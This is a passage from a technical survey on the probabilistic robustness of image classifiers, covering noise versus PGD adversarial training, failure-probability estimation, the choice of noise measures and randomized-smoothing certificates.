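At the training radius, noise training leads on six of the seven datasets. The exception is MNIST, where PGD leads by half a point with a smaller network. Even ordinary training reaches about 85% on CIFAR-10, three points more than PGD's 82%, which agrees with the 2022 figure of 82.32%. So at this noise level, PGD training loses more correct answers on clean images than it saves in noise.

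At radius 0.12, nearly four times the training radius, PGD still leads clearly on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, but noise training leads on the other three datasets. The network can matter more than the training method. For ViT-L, a large pre-trained vision transformer, the product on CIFAR-10 at the 1% tolerance is about 95% with ordinary training, 96% with noise training and 86% with PGD.

The benchmark's generalization errors appear to include misclassified images. Zhang and colleagues define this error as the noise score on training images minus the noise score on test images, and report 11.4 points for PGD on CIFAR-10 at the training radius. But the test score is 99.63%, so the difference could be at most 0.37 points. If misclassified images are also counted, the test score is about 83.5%, and a gap of 11.4 points is possible. The gap for uniform-noise training is 4.83 points.

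They explain the difference with a bound on the generalization error. For adversarial training, the bound has an extra term that grows with the radius and does not vanish as the training set grows. But this term is positive even at radius zero, where adversarial training is the same as ordinary training, so the bound is too loose to explain the size of the gap.

### Training under one noise and testing under another

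A measure that works in training may not match the noise in deployment. Zhang and colleagues therefore took networks trained on uniform, Gaussian or Laplace noise and tested each on all three types, confining all the noise to the same l_infinity ball. The scores below are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and again count only correctly classified images.

| Training | Uniform, radius 0.12 | Gaussian, radius 0.12 | Uniform, radius 0.10 | Gaussian, radius 0.08 |
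|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.07 | 30.60 | 61.65 | 61.88 |
| Uniform noise | 70.48 | 49.32 | 82.32 | 82.46 |
| Gaussian noise | 85.32 | 70.46 | 92.14 | 92.23 |
| Laplace noise | 84.40 | 66.42 | 91.97 | 92.09 |
| PGD | 94.85 | 91.54 | 96.59 | 96.68 |

At radius 0.12, training with uniform noise seems to transfer badly: its score drops from 70.48% to 49.32% when the test noise becomes Gaussian. Adversarial training with PGD loses only about three points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes models highly robust under diverse noise distributions.

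A simpler explanation is that Gaussian noise at a given radius acts like uniform noise at a radius about 25% larger. In the last two columns, the scores for Gaussian noise at radius 0.08 and uniform noise at radius 0.10 differ by less than 0.25 points for all five networks.

This pattern would arise if the Gaussian noise were confined in a common way, by drawing each change with a standard deviation equal to the radius and moving any change larger than the radius back to that limit. After this clipping, the standard deviation is 0.72 times the radius, compared with 0.58 times for uniform noise, so Gaussian noise at radius 0.08 would be as strong as uniform noise at radius 0.0995. The Laplace scores are slightly lower than the Gaussian ones, which suggests slightly stronger noise. That would follow if the mean absolute change of the Laplace noise equaled the radius before clipping, because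 its standard deviation after clipping would then be 1.26 times that of uniform noise, compared with 1.24 times for Gaussian noise. If its standard deviation before clipping equaled the radius instead, the ratio would be only 1.11. These scales are inferred from the scores, which they fit closely.

The theory supports this. When a classifier's score depends on many colour values, independent changes to them add up to a nearly Gaussian total whatever their individual distribution, so only the standard deviation matters. On CIFAR-10, the experiment therefore mostly compares weaker noise with stronger noise. It does not test correlated noise, such as a change in brightness, because all three measures change each colour value independently.

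Stronger training noise may also explain part of the advantage of Gaussian training. If we multiply by clean accuracy, the Gaussian-trained and PGD networks both score about 80% under uniform noise of radius 0.12. A proper control would be uniform-noise training at about 10/255. In the earlier CIFAR-10 experiment by Wang and colleagues, noise training at radius 25/255 beat adversarial training under noise of that radius, which supports matching the training strength to the test strength. They advise choosing a training measure that covers every perturbation of concern, and find that training on noise stronger than the expected test noise generally works well. On MNIST, even training with heavy-tailed Cauchy noise gave decent accuracy under uniform noise.

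MNIST also provides a case that scale cannot explain. These are the PRBench scores at radius 0.45, where clean accuracy exceeds 99% for all three networks and the denominator hardly matters:

| Training | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.45 | 92.47 |
| PGD | 97.78 | 90.42 |
| Uniform noise | 97.75 | 98.76 |

The PGD network performs much better than the ordinary one under uniform noise, but worse under Gaussian noise on the same set. Switching from uniform to Gaussian noise improves the ordinary network's performance and worsens the PGD network's. Gaussian noise is therefore not simply stronger or weaker than uniform noise, since that should change both networks' performance in the same direction.

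Part of the reason may be the thresholding that Ford and colleagues suspected in an adversarially trained MNIST network. If the network treats a black pixel as ink once its value rises above 0.4, uniform noise of radius 0.45 would push about 6% of black pixels over this threshold. Gaussian noise confined as described above would push about 19% over it, because many changes end up exactly at the boundary of the set. This would explain the PGD network's loss but not the ordinary network's gain. The reversal also occurs only at the largest radius, since the PGD network leads under both measures at 0.40.

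### Estimating failure probabilities

All of these scores are estimates from samples, but the sampling error is small for an average over a dataset. With 10,000 test images, drawing one random perturbation per image adds a standard error of at most 0.5 percentage points, and drawing 100 per image adds at most 0.05.

A tolerance is harder to test, because it requires a verdict on every image separately. In PRBench, an image meets the 1% tolerance if at most one of its 100 perturbed copies is misclassified. The chance of passing depends on the true failure probability as follows:

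| True failure probability | Correct verdict at ρ = 0.01 | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | pass | 91% |
| 0.01 | pass | 74% |
| 0.02 | fail | 40% |
| 0.03 | fail | 19% |
| 0.05 | fail | 4% |

An image that fails three times as often as allowed still passes in about one test out of five. Averaging over images does not remove these mistakes unless wrong passes and wrong failures happen to balance. However, the mistakes are probably too rare to change the CIFAR-10 ranking. For the network trained on uniform noise, 97.02% of correctly classified images pass at a tolerance of 5% and 94.90% pass at 1%, so only about 2% of them have estimated failure rates between the two limits, where most of the wrong passes would occur. The network's lead over PGD at the 1% tolerance is about 7 points.

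For a claim about one image, 100 draws are too few. Even if none of them causes an error, an evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the image's failure probability is below 3%. To show at the same confidence that it is below 1%, the evaluator needs 299 draws without an error, and an image whose true failure probability is 0.5% would pass this test only 22% of the time. Distinguishing a failure probability of 0.5% from one of 1%, with a 5% chance of mistaking either for the other, takes about 3,000 draws.

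The number of draws needed to test a model grows in inverse proportion to the failure probability tolerated. Estimating the failure probability takes more draws than checking whether it is below the tolerance. For example, estimating a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ to within about 10% takes around 100 million draws per image.

Webb and colleagues proposed multilevel splitting for such rare failures. The method breaks one very small probability into a product of larger ones. Let s be the highest score the network gives to a wrong label minus the score of the correct label, so a positive s means an error. The procedure can run like this:

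1. Draw 1,000 perturbations from the measure and compute s for each.
2. Choose a level that the top 10% exceed, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again, and move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes s below the level. The steps must follow a rule that keeps the original measure's relative weights above the level.
4. Choose a new level from these perturbations, and repeat until the level reaches zero.

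Each stage multiplies the estimate by 0.1, except the last, which multiplies it by the share of perturbations with positive s. A failure probability of 10⁻¹² therefore takes about 12 stages. With 100 random steps per copy, this takes just over a million network evaluations. If the copies were independent, the standard error would be about a third of the true value. Plain sampling would need about nine trillion draws for the same precision.

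The method needs the network's scores but not its gradients. Zhang and colleagues note that later estimators are more efficient when gradients are available.

Splitting relies on the score rising gradually towards the errors. If a small error region lies among perturbations with very low s, the early stages will probably discard everything near it, and the estimate will be too low. Copies of the same survivor also remain similar unless they move far enough apart, so the true standard error is larger than the ideal figure. An evaluator can check for both problems by repeating the procedure with different starting draws and with more random steps. If the estimates disagree widely, none is reliable, but agreement does not rule out an error region that every run missed.

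## Choosing a measure when the real noise is unknown

Noise training, CVaR training and estimates of failure probabilities all need a measure to sample from. An engineer often knows only how far each input can deviate, not how likely each deviation is. Most researchers then use the uniform measure, and the best argument for doing so comes from control theory.

### The uniformity principle

Barmish and Lagoa (1997), in *The Uniform Distribution*, asked what an engineer can promise about the risk of failure without statistics on the uncertain parameters. Lagoa and Barmish (2002), in *Distributionally Robust Monte Carlo Simulation*, explain the answer. They know only that each deviation δᵢ lies between −rᵢ and rᵢ, and they admit every measure with three properties:

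- the coordinates are independent;
- positive and negative deviations are equally likely;
- a larger deviation is never more likely than a smaller one.

Let G be the set of perturbations with a good outcome. If G is convex and symmetric (it contains −δ whenever it contains δ), then every admissible measure gives G at least as high a probability as the uniform measure does.

The one-dimensional case shows why. Let the deviation lie between −1 and 1, and let G be the interval from −0.9 to 0.9. Every admissible measure is a mixture of uniform measures on intervals from −t to t, where t = 0 means no deviation. Those with t ≤ 0.9 always give a good outcome, and the rest do so with probability 0.9/t. This probability is lowest at t = 1, where it is 0.9, so no mixture can give a lower probability than the uniform measure on the full interval. The centre-peaked measure, for example, gives 0.99. The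 end-peaked measure gives 0.81, but it is not admissible because it makes large deviations more likely than small ones.

The same argument works in more dimensions when applied to one coordinate at a time. If the other coordinates are uniform, the average chance of a good outcome falls as the remaining coordinate moves away from zero, so the widest interval is again the worst.

When the theorem applies, a single uniform simulation gives a guarantee for the whole class of measures. In Lagoa and Barmish's example, a least-squares problem with 15 uncertain numbers, the solution meets its error limit under every perturbation up to size 0.0112. At size 0.018, about 60% larger, the estimated probability of exceeding the limit is about 0.0001 under uniform sampling, and no admissible measure makes it higher. *Worst-case properties of the uniform distribution and randomized algorithms for robustness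 analysis* (1998) also found the uniform distribution optimal for parameters in a box, under two worst-case criteria of its own.

If G has another shape, the uniform measure can be far too optimistic. The classifier that errs for δ between 0.02 and 0.12 fails with probability 0.05 under the uniform measure on the interval from −1 to 1. Under the uniform measure from −0.12 to 0.12, which is also admissible, it fails with probability 0.42. Lagoa and Barmish give a real case, an electrical circuit with two uncertain capacitors. Uniform sampling over the full ranges gives a 69% probability that the voltage stays within its limit, but sampling from narrower ranges around the nominal values lowers the estimate to 49%.

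Their truncation principle covers these cases. Whatever the shape of G, the lowest probability over the class equals the lowest over uniform measures on smaller boxes with the same centre. With two capacitors, one can search the box sizes on a grid, but a CIFAR-10 image would need a separate width for each of its 3,072 colour values, which is too many to search this way.

### Do classifiers meet the conditions?

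For a linear classifier with two labels, G is everything on one side of a flat boundary. This region is convex but not symmetric, so the theorem applies instead to the slab between the boundary and its mirror image. Since every admissible measure is symmetric, exactly half of the probability outside the slab falls on errors. The uniform measure is therefore the worst admissible one for every picture that the classifier labels correctly without noise. With ten labels, G is an intersection of half-spaces, and the same argument shows that no admissible measure can more than double the uniform failure probability.

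Neural networks have curved or jagged decision regions, so G need not be convex. Lagoa and Barmish have a version for round balls that requires less of G. It admits measures whose density depends only on the length of δ and never increases with that length. The uniform measure is the worst of these if G is star-shaped, meaning that shrinking a harmless perturbation never makes it harmful. Bungert and colleagues found pictures that violate even this condition, because a network mislabels them although it labels many noisy copies correctly. At such a picture, a measure with all its weight on δ = 0 is admissible, and the network is always wrong under it.

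The truncation principle gives a practical check for round balls, where only one radius has to vary. One can measure the failure probability at several smaller radii and see whether it ever exceeds the value at the full radius. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, by Wang and colleagues, reports similar measurements on the cube for one ResNet-18, which keeps 99.71% of its correct CIFAR-10 predictions under uniform noise of radius 4/255, 99.30% at 8/255 and 97.26% at 16/255. On average, wider noise causes more failures here, as the principle predicts. Individual images may behave differently, and so may boxes with unequal sides.

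Independence is a more serious restriction than the shape of G, because the principle identifies only the worst independent noise, and a classifier can be much more vulnerable to correlated noise. The classifier that errs when the average colour value rises by more than 4 steps has a flat boundary, so it meets the conditions. In the cube of radius 8/255, its failure probability is below 10⁻¹⁶⁶ under every admissible measure, but it fails a quarter of the time under the brightness measure, which shifts all values together.

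### Uniform in which coordinates?

Whether a measure is uniform depends on how the input is described. This weakens another common argument for the uniform measure, that it assumes the least because it has the highest entropy of all measures on a bounded set.

Pictures offer a simple example, because a stored colour value is not proportional to the amount of light. As *Foundation of Affective Computing and Interaction* (2025) explains, most cameras map brightness through a gamma function before they store it. Suppose that the stored value is proportional to the square root of the light, which is close to common practice. Take a dark pixel with a stored value of 24 and let it vary by 16 steps, from 8 to 40. The light then varies from 64 to 1,600 in suitable units. Both descriptions define exactly the same set of pictures, but they give different uniform measures:

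| The classifier errs when the stored value is | Uniform in the stored value | Uniform in the light |
|---|---|---|
| above 32 | 25% | 37.5% |
| below 16 | 25% | 12.5% |

With a tolerance of 0.3, the classifier that errs above 32 passes if the evaluator samples stored values but fails if they sample light. The two densities differ by a factor of at most 5/3 for a single pixel, at the bright end, but by a factor of about 10⁶⁸¹ for 3,072 equally dark colour values.

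The uniformity principle does not determine which description to use, because its conditions also depend on the description. Deviations that are symmetric in one description are asymmetric in the other. For example, the stored value 24 is in the middle of its range, but the corresponding amount of light, 576, is well below the middle of its range of 64 to 1,600.

Levene and Harris scale their Gaussian noise by the standard deviation of each numeric input, so it doesn't matter whether a length is in metres or centimetres. The noise still depends on any nonlinear encoding, such as gamma. The scaling also introduces a new choice, which is to add more noise to inputs that vary more in the data. For example, an MNIST pixel that is black in every picture gets no noise.

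### What camera noise looks like

Measuring a particular camera's noise could show which perturbation measure to use for it. The usual model for raw sensor data, before the camera processes them, combines shot noise, which comes from the random arrival of light and grows with brightness, with read noise, which comes from the electronics and does not depend on brightness. *RAW-Domain Degradation Models for Realistic Smartphone Super-Resolution* (2026) uses a Gaussian approximation in which a pixel with light L has noise variance aL + b. The constants a and b change with the camera's sensitivity setting (ISO) and the colour channel, so the paper calibrates them separately for each ISO level and each of four channels, two of them green.

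This noise depends on the picture, and the encoding changes that dependence. If the camera stores √L, small noise has a standard deviation of about ½√(a + b/L) in the stored value. Shot noise then has the same strength everywhere and read noise is strongest in dark areas, whereas the raw noise was strongest in bright areas. *YOND* (2025), a denoising method, works on raw images because their noise is stable and well defined until unknown nonlinear processing transforms it.

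Some of the noise is also shared between pixels. The sensor model in *Physics-Guided Rectified Flow for Low-light RAW Image Enhancement* (2025) includes row noise and fixed-pattern noise as well as shot noise and rounding. If all 96 colour values in each row of a CIFAR-10 picture changed by the same random amount, the picture's average colour value would vary almost ten times as much as under independent noise of the same strength. *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (2026) reports that shot noise plus simple Gaussian read noise is not enough to describe realistic low-light images.

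Calibration is harder than the formula suggests. In *DiffPhysCam* (2025), a camera simulator, the noise variance should have been linear in brightness, but measurements from different camera settings did not fall on one line. *DiffPhysCam* used a single setting and then adjusted the parameters by eye. *SNIC* (2025) found that the benefit of capturing a sensor's dark noise varies substantially between sensors, and that some cameras, such as the one in the iPhone 11 Pro, alter the noise in raw images depending on the scene. A calibrated measure is much better than a guess for the camera and settings it came from, but it may not carry over to another camera.

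### The worst measure in a family

An evaluator who cannot pick one measure can allow a family of them and report the worst result. The dual form of CVaR already does this for measures close to a reference measure μ, but it still needs μ. Wang and colleagues drop the reference. For a labelled input (x, y) and a family P of measures on the perturbation set, they define non-parametric probabilistic robustness as

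inf over m in P of Prob(h(x + δ) = y), with δ drawn from m.

They average this over the inputs. The result is never below the worst-case score, and equals it if P contains every measure. If P contains the uniform measure, the result is at most the score under uniform noise.

Restricting P to continuous measures hardly changes this, because an ordinary network's mistakes usually fill small regions, and a continuous measure can put all its weight in one of them. So only the restrictions on P keep the score above the worst case, and the evaluator has to choose a family of measures instead of a single measure.

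Their family consists of Gaussian mixtures, which combine K Gaussian distributions. A full covariance matrix for 3,072 colour values has over nine million entries, so the mixture lives in a smaller space, of 128 dimensions for example. The method works as follows:

1. A small network takes features of the picture from the classifier and outputs the weights, means and covariances of the K Gaussians.
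2. The method draws a vector from this mixture and enlarges it to the size of the picture by bicubic interpolation, which makes neighbouring pixels change together.
3. A scaled tanh function keeps every change within the radius.
4. Training adjusts the small network, but not the classifier, to reduce the lead of the correct label's score over the highest wrong one.
5. The method then draws new perturbations for test pictures and counts how many predictions stay correct.

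Choosing one of K Gaussians is a discrete step with no useful gradient, so during training the method replaces it with a smooth weighted average of all K. Variants let the measure depend on the picture, the true label, both or neither.

### One set, seven scores

Wang and colleagues report the following scores for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the l_infinity ball of radius 16/255. Each score is a percentage of the test pictures that the network classifies correctly without noise (87.72% of the test set).

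| Perturbations | Predictions that stay correct |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 97.21 |
| Gaussian | 95.28 |
| Laplace | 95.13 |
| Learned mixture (K = 7, depends on picture and label) | 76.29 |
| CW attack, 3 steps | 3.30 |
| PGD attack, 3 steps | 3.10 |
| Auto-Attack | 0.00 |

The Gaussian and Laplace scores are lower than the uniform score, even though under the uniformity principle the uniform measure is the worst in its class for well-behaved regions. This is probably because clipping, which the noise-transfer results suggested, concentrates weight at the edges, so the Gaussian and Laplace measures no longer belong to that class.

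The learned measure also changes the ranking of networks. ResNet-18 comes first of four under uniform noise but third under the learned measure. The last column gives the lowest score the search found using features from any of the four networks, instead of only those of the network under test.

| Network | Uniform | Learned, own features | Learned, lowest of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.21 | 76.29 | 76.27 |
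| WRN-50 | 96.25 | 81.32 | 77.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 94.94 | 86.84 | 80.12 |
| VGG16 | 93.36 | 74.53 | 74.47 |

Most of ResNet-50's apparent lead of more than 10 points over ResNet-18 came from a poor search. When the search used ResNet-18's features, it found a measure that lowers ResNet-50's score by nearly seven points.

### An upper bound on a minimum

Any measure that the search finds gives a score at or above the true minimum over the family. Wang and colleagues describe their estimate as conservative and want to use it to answer the question "how robust can the model be at least?" The estimate is more conservative than the uniform score, but it is not a lower bound on robustness over the family, because a better search might find a lower score.

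In experiments by Wang and colleagues on a small subset of CIFAR-10, the score fell with both longer training and more Gaussians. A single Gaussian lowered it to 0.50 after 100 rounds of training and 0.34 after 500, while three Gaussians lowered it to 0.39 and 0.25. The main experiments stopped after 50 rounds, though they used much more data. Wang and colleagues also bound the gap between Gaussian mixtures and a larger family by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two measures assign to the same event. If the larger family includes point masses, the bound does not help, because the distance between a point mass and any continuous measure is 1.

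The variants allow a sharper test. A measure that may depend on the picture can always ignore it, so letting it depend on the picture cannot raise the true minimum. It should often lower it. Suppose half of the pictures fail only when noise brightens them, and the other half only when it darkens them. A single measure causes at most 50% errors, but a separate measure for each picture can cause 100%. With K = 7 and radius 16/255, the ablation on ResNet-18 gave these scores:

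| The measure may depend on | With trained enlargement | Without enlargement |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 73.25 | 52.73 |
| the label | 64.88 | 36.92 |
| the picture | 84.17 | 69.00 |
| the picture and the label | 76.27 | 51.76 |

Dependence on the label lowers the score, as the theory predicts, but dependence on the picture raises it by 11 points with enlargement and 16 without. The search for a picture-dependent measure must therefore have missed much worse measures. It has to learn a rule that produces a harmful distribution for each new test picture, which is harder than learning one distribution that harms many pictures. This table contradicts Wang and colleagues' conclusion that stronger dependence consistently gives lower scores.

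The right-hand column comes from searches directly over colour values. Wang and colleagues left these out of the main results because training took a lot of computation and was unstable. The scores are 15 to 28 points lower, partly because the enlarged perturbations are smooth and cannot change single pixels independently. The score under the "learned measure" on this one set therefore ranges from 37% to 84%, depending on the variant. An evaluator who reports such a score should also report the family and the length of the search.

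It is also unclear whether the learned measures resemble any real noise. The search follows the classifier's gradients, and some variants use the true label, but camera noise depends on neither. Wang and colleagues support the method by comparing it with everyday corruptions. Under mild motion blur, ResNet-18 keeps 73.65% of its correct CIFAR-10 predictions, much closer to the learned score of 76.29% than to the uniform score of 97.21%. On Tiny ImageNet, however, the same kind of blur leaves only 33.78% correct, against a learned score of 53.20%. Blur can change colour values by more than 16 steps, so a score for this cube is not a lower limit on accuracy under blur.

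### A list of measures for each input

An evaluator who can list the plausible measures does not need to search a large family of them. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) gives each input x a collection U(x) of measures and defines the loss as the highest failure probability under any of them. This is the average-case loss if U(x) contains a single measure, and the worst-case loss if U(x) consists of a point mass at each permitted perturbation.

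We can judge each classifier by the larger of its losses under the grain and brightness measures. Classifier A, which reacts to average brightness, then has a loss of 0.25, and classifier B, which reacts to differences between neighbouring pixels, has a loss of 1. Taking the maximum avoids having to decide how often each kind of noise occurs, which mixing the two measures would require.

Ahmadi and colleagues prove that a proper learner succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension. It draws m perturbations from each of k measures for every training input and chooses the classifier with the lowest loss on this sample. It needs

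n = O((VC · log(mk/α) + log(1/β))/α²)

training inputs, with m of order log(1/α)/α². The number of training inputs grows only with the logarithm of k, although the number of perturbed copies grows in proportion to k. There is no conflict with the classes that defeat every proper learner, because those depend on the jump in the tolerant loss, and this loss has no jump.

The list may also be infinite if k representative measures cover it. If every measure in U(x) is within total variation distance τ of some representative, training on the representatives adds at most τ to the error. This works for Gaussian noise around a slightly shifted picture. With σ = 0.5 and a shift of length 0.1, the distance is 0.08. It does not work for uniform measures on balls of slightly different sizes, since in 3,072 dimensions the measures for radius ε and 0.99 ε are almost at distance 1. The representatives also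 suffice if the density of each measure in U(x) at any point is no higher than the highest density among the representatives there. The failure probability under each measure is then at most the sum of the failure probabilities under the representatives, so the guarantee weakens by a factor of up to k.

### Learning the set and the measure from examples

Fog, blur and lighting changes do not fit into a norm ball of reasonable size and are hard to describe with a formula. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn such perturbations from pairs of pictures, one a perturbed version of the other. They train a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that learns to turn a picture x and a short list of numbers z into a perturbed copy g(z, x). The perturbation set consists of all copies with ‖z‖ ≤ ε. Drawing z from a Gaussian distribution restricted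 to this ball gives a measure on the set.

They require the set to contain a close approximation of every real perturbed picture, because otherwise a worst-case test would miss real perturbations. They also require the measure to make real perturbed pictures likely, because otherwise sampling would produce unhelpful training data. They prove that successfully training the autoencoder gives both properties, but the bound for the measure contains a constant that grows exponentially with the radius and with the remaining training error. On CIFAR-10 with 12 kinds of blur, weather and digital corruption, the closest member of the set had an average error of 0.005, compared with 0.029 for a random draw.

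They then trained classifiers in three ways. The last column uses the most harmful z within a radius of 10.2, which covers three quarters of the real corruptions.

| Training data | Clean | Known corruptions | New corruptions | Most harmful z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The corrupted pictures themselves | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 17.8 |
| Random draws from the learned measure | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 43.4 |
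| Most harmful members of the learned set | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 55.6 |

Training on random draws and training with a worst-case search give almost the same accuracy on real corruptions, and both beat training on the original data. The search helps only against a worst-case choice of z. The learned measure did less well on lighting. When a network had to label the materials in a photograph, training on real photographs under different lights gave 45.2% accuracy on new lighting, compared with 41.5% for training on random draws from the learned measure.

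Learning from pairs also avoids the problem of coordinates, because the data determine what counts as a small change. But the method needs examples of the perturbations, and the learned set will probably leave out any kind of damage that the pairs don't include.

### When the set itself is uncertain

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* (Lechner, Pathak and Urner, 2023) keeps the worst-case loss and assumes only that the true perturbation set belongs to a known class of candidates. The easiest case is a chain of nested sets, such as balls of unknown radius. If some classifier in H has zero worst-case risk under the true set, the learner can look for the largest candidate under which some classifier still fits the whole sample. This candidate contains the true set, so a classifier that is robust to it is also robust to the true set. The required sample size is finite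 for every finite VC dimension, but the bound grows like VC · 2^VC, which is 10,240 for a VC dimension of 10.

Choosing the largest plausible radius is cautious for a worst-case loss but not necessarily for a measure-based one. Under the uniform measure, for example, a larger set can have a lower failure probability.

If no classifier has zero risk, samples alone are not enough, even for a chain of sets and a class of VC dimension 1. Lechner and colleagues give the learner a perfect attack oracle, which either certifies that a classifier withstands every perturbation in the true set at a given input or returns one that changes the predicted label. The oracle lets the learner find out which candidate sets are large enough. If a classifier of zero risk exists, the oracle also suffices for a finite number of chains, such as l_1, l_2 and l_infinity balls, each of unknown radius.

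Even with the oracle, a learner cannot always find a robust classifier when it does not know the perturbation sets. Suppose two equally common inputs lie on a line, at −3 with label 1 and at 3 with label 0, and the classifiers are thresholds. The left input can move by a distance a and the right one by b, where a + b = 6 but the learner knows neither number. Only a threshold at −3 + a protects both, and no finite number of queries is guaranteed to find it. If abstaining on perturbed inputs is not penalized, a classifier that abstains between the two inputs works for every a and b.

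### What each approach needs in advance

| Approach | Needed in advance |
|---|---|
| Uniform measure, by the uniformity principle | limits and suitable coordinates; independent, symmetric noise that favours small changes; a good region of the right shape |
| Calibrated noise model | recordings from the same camera, at each setting |
| Non-parametric probabilistic robustness | a set, a family of measures and the classifier's gradients |
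| Distributional adversarial loss | a list of measures, or representatives close to all of them |
| Learned perturbation sets | pairs of original and perturbed inputs |
| Uncertain perturbation sets | a class that contains the true set, and often an attack oracle or permission to abstain |

Engineers often know more than which perturbations are possible, but not enough to specify a single measure. A list of measures suits this case best. For example, calibrating a camera at five ISO levels gives five noise models. The engineer can train against the worst of the five without guessing how often the camera will use each level, and can add a model of brightness shifts or motion blur as a sixth.

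## Using a measure to certify a whole set

A classifier that passes a noise test may still fail under attack. Randomized smoothing uses noise to build a second classifier that provably withstands every perturbation in a set, though the guarantee does not cover the original classifier. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) start from any base classifier f and a noise measure. To label a picture x, the second classifier adds random noise to many copies of x, classifies each copy with f, and returns the most common label.

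The vote is stable because similar pictures have similar noisy copies. Suppose f gives label A to a share p_A of the noisy copies of x. Moving x by δ shifts the distribution of these copies by δ, which changes p_A by at most the total variation distance between the original and shifted distributions. For any f, A keeps its majority if p_A minus this distance is above 1/2.

### Uniform noise on a cube

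Let the noise be uniform on the cube of half-width λ. The certificate takes five steps:

1. The noisy copies of x fill a cube centred at x, and those of x + δ fill the same cube shifted by δ.
2. A point of the first cube lies outside the second only if, in some coordinate i, it is within |δᵢ| of the face that the shift moves away from. These points form a strip with a fraction |δᵢ|/(2λ) of the cube's volume.
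3. All the strips together hold at most the sum of these fractions, so the two cubes share at least 1 − ‖δ‖₁/(2λ) of their volume.
4. In the worst case, f answers A everywhere in the strips, which the shift loses, and never answers A in the region that the shift adds. The share of A then falls by at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ).
5. A therefore keeps its majority whenever ‖δ‖₁ < 2λ(p_A − 1/2).

For example, if λ = 1, colour values range from 0 to 1, and p_A = 0.9, the certified l_1 radius is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, or 204 of the 255 steps. An attacker can move one colour value by almost 204 steps, or spread the same total over many values, without changing the vote.

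The noise is drawn from a cube, but the certified set is a cross-polytope that takes up only about 10⁻⁹⁶⁷⁹ of the cube's volume. In practice, sampling never draws a perturbation from the certified set. A typical draw has an l_1 norm of 1,536, which is 1,920 times the certified radius.

Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) published this certificate as a warm-up example in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*. They called the radius inadequate because it cannot exceed λ, even if every noisy copy gets the same label.

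The noise must also spread in every direction. The brightness measure adds one random number to all colour values, so the noisy copies of x lie on a line segment. Changing a single pixel moves them to a parallel segment that shares no points with the first, so the overlap is zero and the proof gives no guarantee.

Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, avoid this requirement by using noise that they do not add to the picture. For each colour value, they draw a cut point uniformly between 0 and 2λ, with λ at least 1/2. They then replace the value with the midpoint of the part of the range from 0 to 1 that contains it. A perturbation changes the result only if a cut falls between an old value and its new one. This has probability |δᵢ|/(2λ) in coordinate i, so the same l_1 radius follows. The cuts may depend on each other, so one random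 number can determine all of them. With λ = 1 and 256 colour levels, there are only 510 cases, so one can classify them all and compute the vote exactly.

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network with additive noise. Levine and Feizi describe the usual procedure, which takes 64 samples to guess the most common label and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its share. The bound usually has a confidence level of 99.9%. If 90% of the 100,000 samples get label A, the lower bound is about 0.897, and the radius in the example falls from 0.8 to about 0.79.

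The procedure also assumes that all the remaining votes go to one other label, so it certifies nothing unless p_A exceeds 1/2. For example, if A has 45% of the votes and no other label has more than 10%, the full theorem gives a radius of 0.35λ, but the usual procedure gives none.

According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), smoothing has two drawbacks, the computation it requires and the remaining chance of error. A stable prediction can still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a classifier both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius.

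### Gaussian noise and round balls

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, Cohen and colleagues prove that the vote withstands every perturbation with Euclidean length below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_B is the share of the runner-up. With two labels this is σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the same distance as in the earlier result on majority votes. The result is tight: for any longer perturbation, some base classifier with the same vote shares changes its vote. Unlike the radius for the cube, R grows without limit as p_A approaches 1.

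Uniform noise on an l_2 ball of radius λ is another natural candidate for l_2 perturbations. Shift the ball by a distance s. A point in the first ball that is closer to the new centre than to the old one also lies in the second ball, and these points form a cap that begins at distance s/2 from the old centre. The overlap consists of this cap and its mirror image. One coordinate of a uniform point in the ball is nearly Gaussian with standard deviation λ/√d, so

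overlap ≈ 2(1 − Φ(s√d/(2λ))).

For d = 3,072, a shift of λ/√d, or 1.8% of the radius, leaves an overlap of 62%. A shift of 10% leaves 0.6%, and a shift of 50% leaves less than 10⁻⁴³. The overlap shrinks much faster than a drawing suggests because, in high dimension, almost all of a ball's volume lies close to the plane through its centre perpendicular to the shift. The certified radius is therefore of order λ/√d.

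λ can be large, which makes this weakness less serious. Noise from a ball of radius 32 has a standard deviation of only 0.577 in each colour value, the same as noise from the cube with λ = 1. The table compares three kinds of noise with this standard deviation, all with p_A = 0.9 and d = 3,072. The last column is in steps of 1/255.

| Noise | Certified l_1 radius | Certified l_2 radius | Certified l_infinity radius |
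|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on the cube | 0.80 | 0.018 | 0.085 steps |
| Gaussian | 0.74 | 0.74 | 3.4 steps |
| Uniform on the l_2 ball | 0.61 | 0.61 | 2.8 steps |

Noise drawn from a cube is the worst of the three at certifying a cube. An l_infinity attacker can shift every coordinate at once, and each shift removes another strip from the overlap between the original and shifted noise cubes.

### Which noise suits which norm

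*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) explains these pairings using the shadow of the noise region. If the noise is uniform on a convex region of volume 1, a tiny shift of the region uncovers a volume equal to the length of the shift times the area of the region's shadow in that direction. The best region minimizes this volume for the attacker's most damaging shift.

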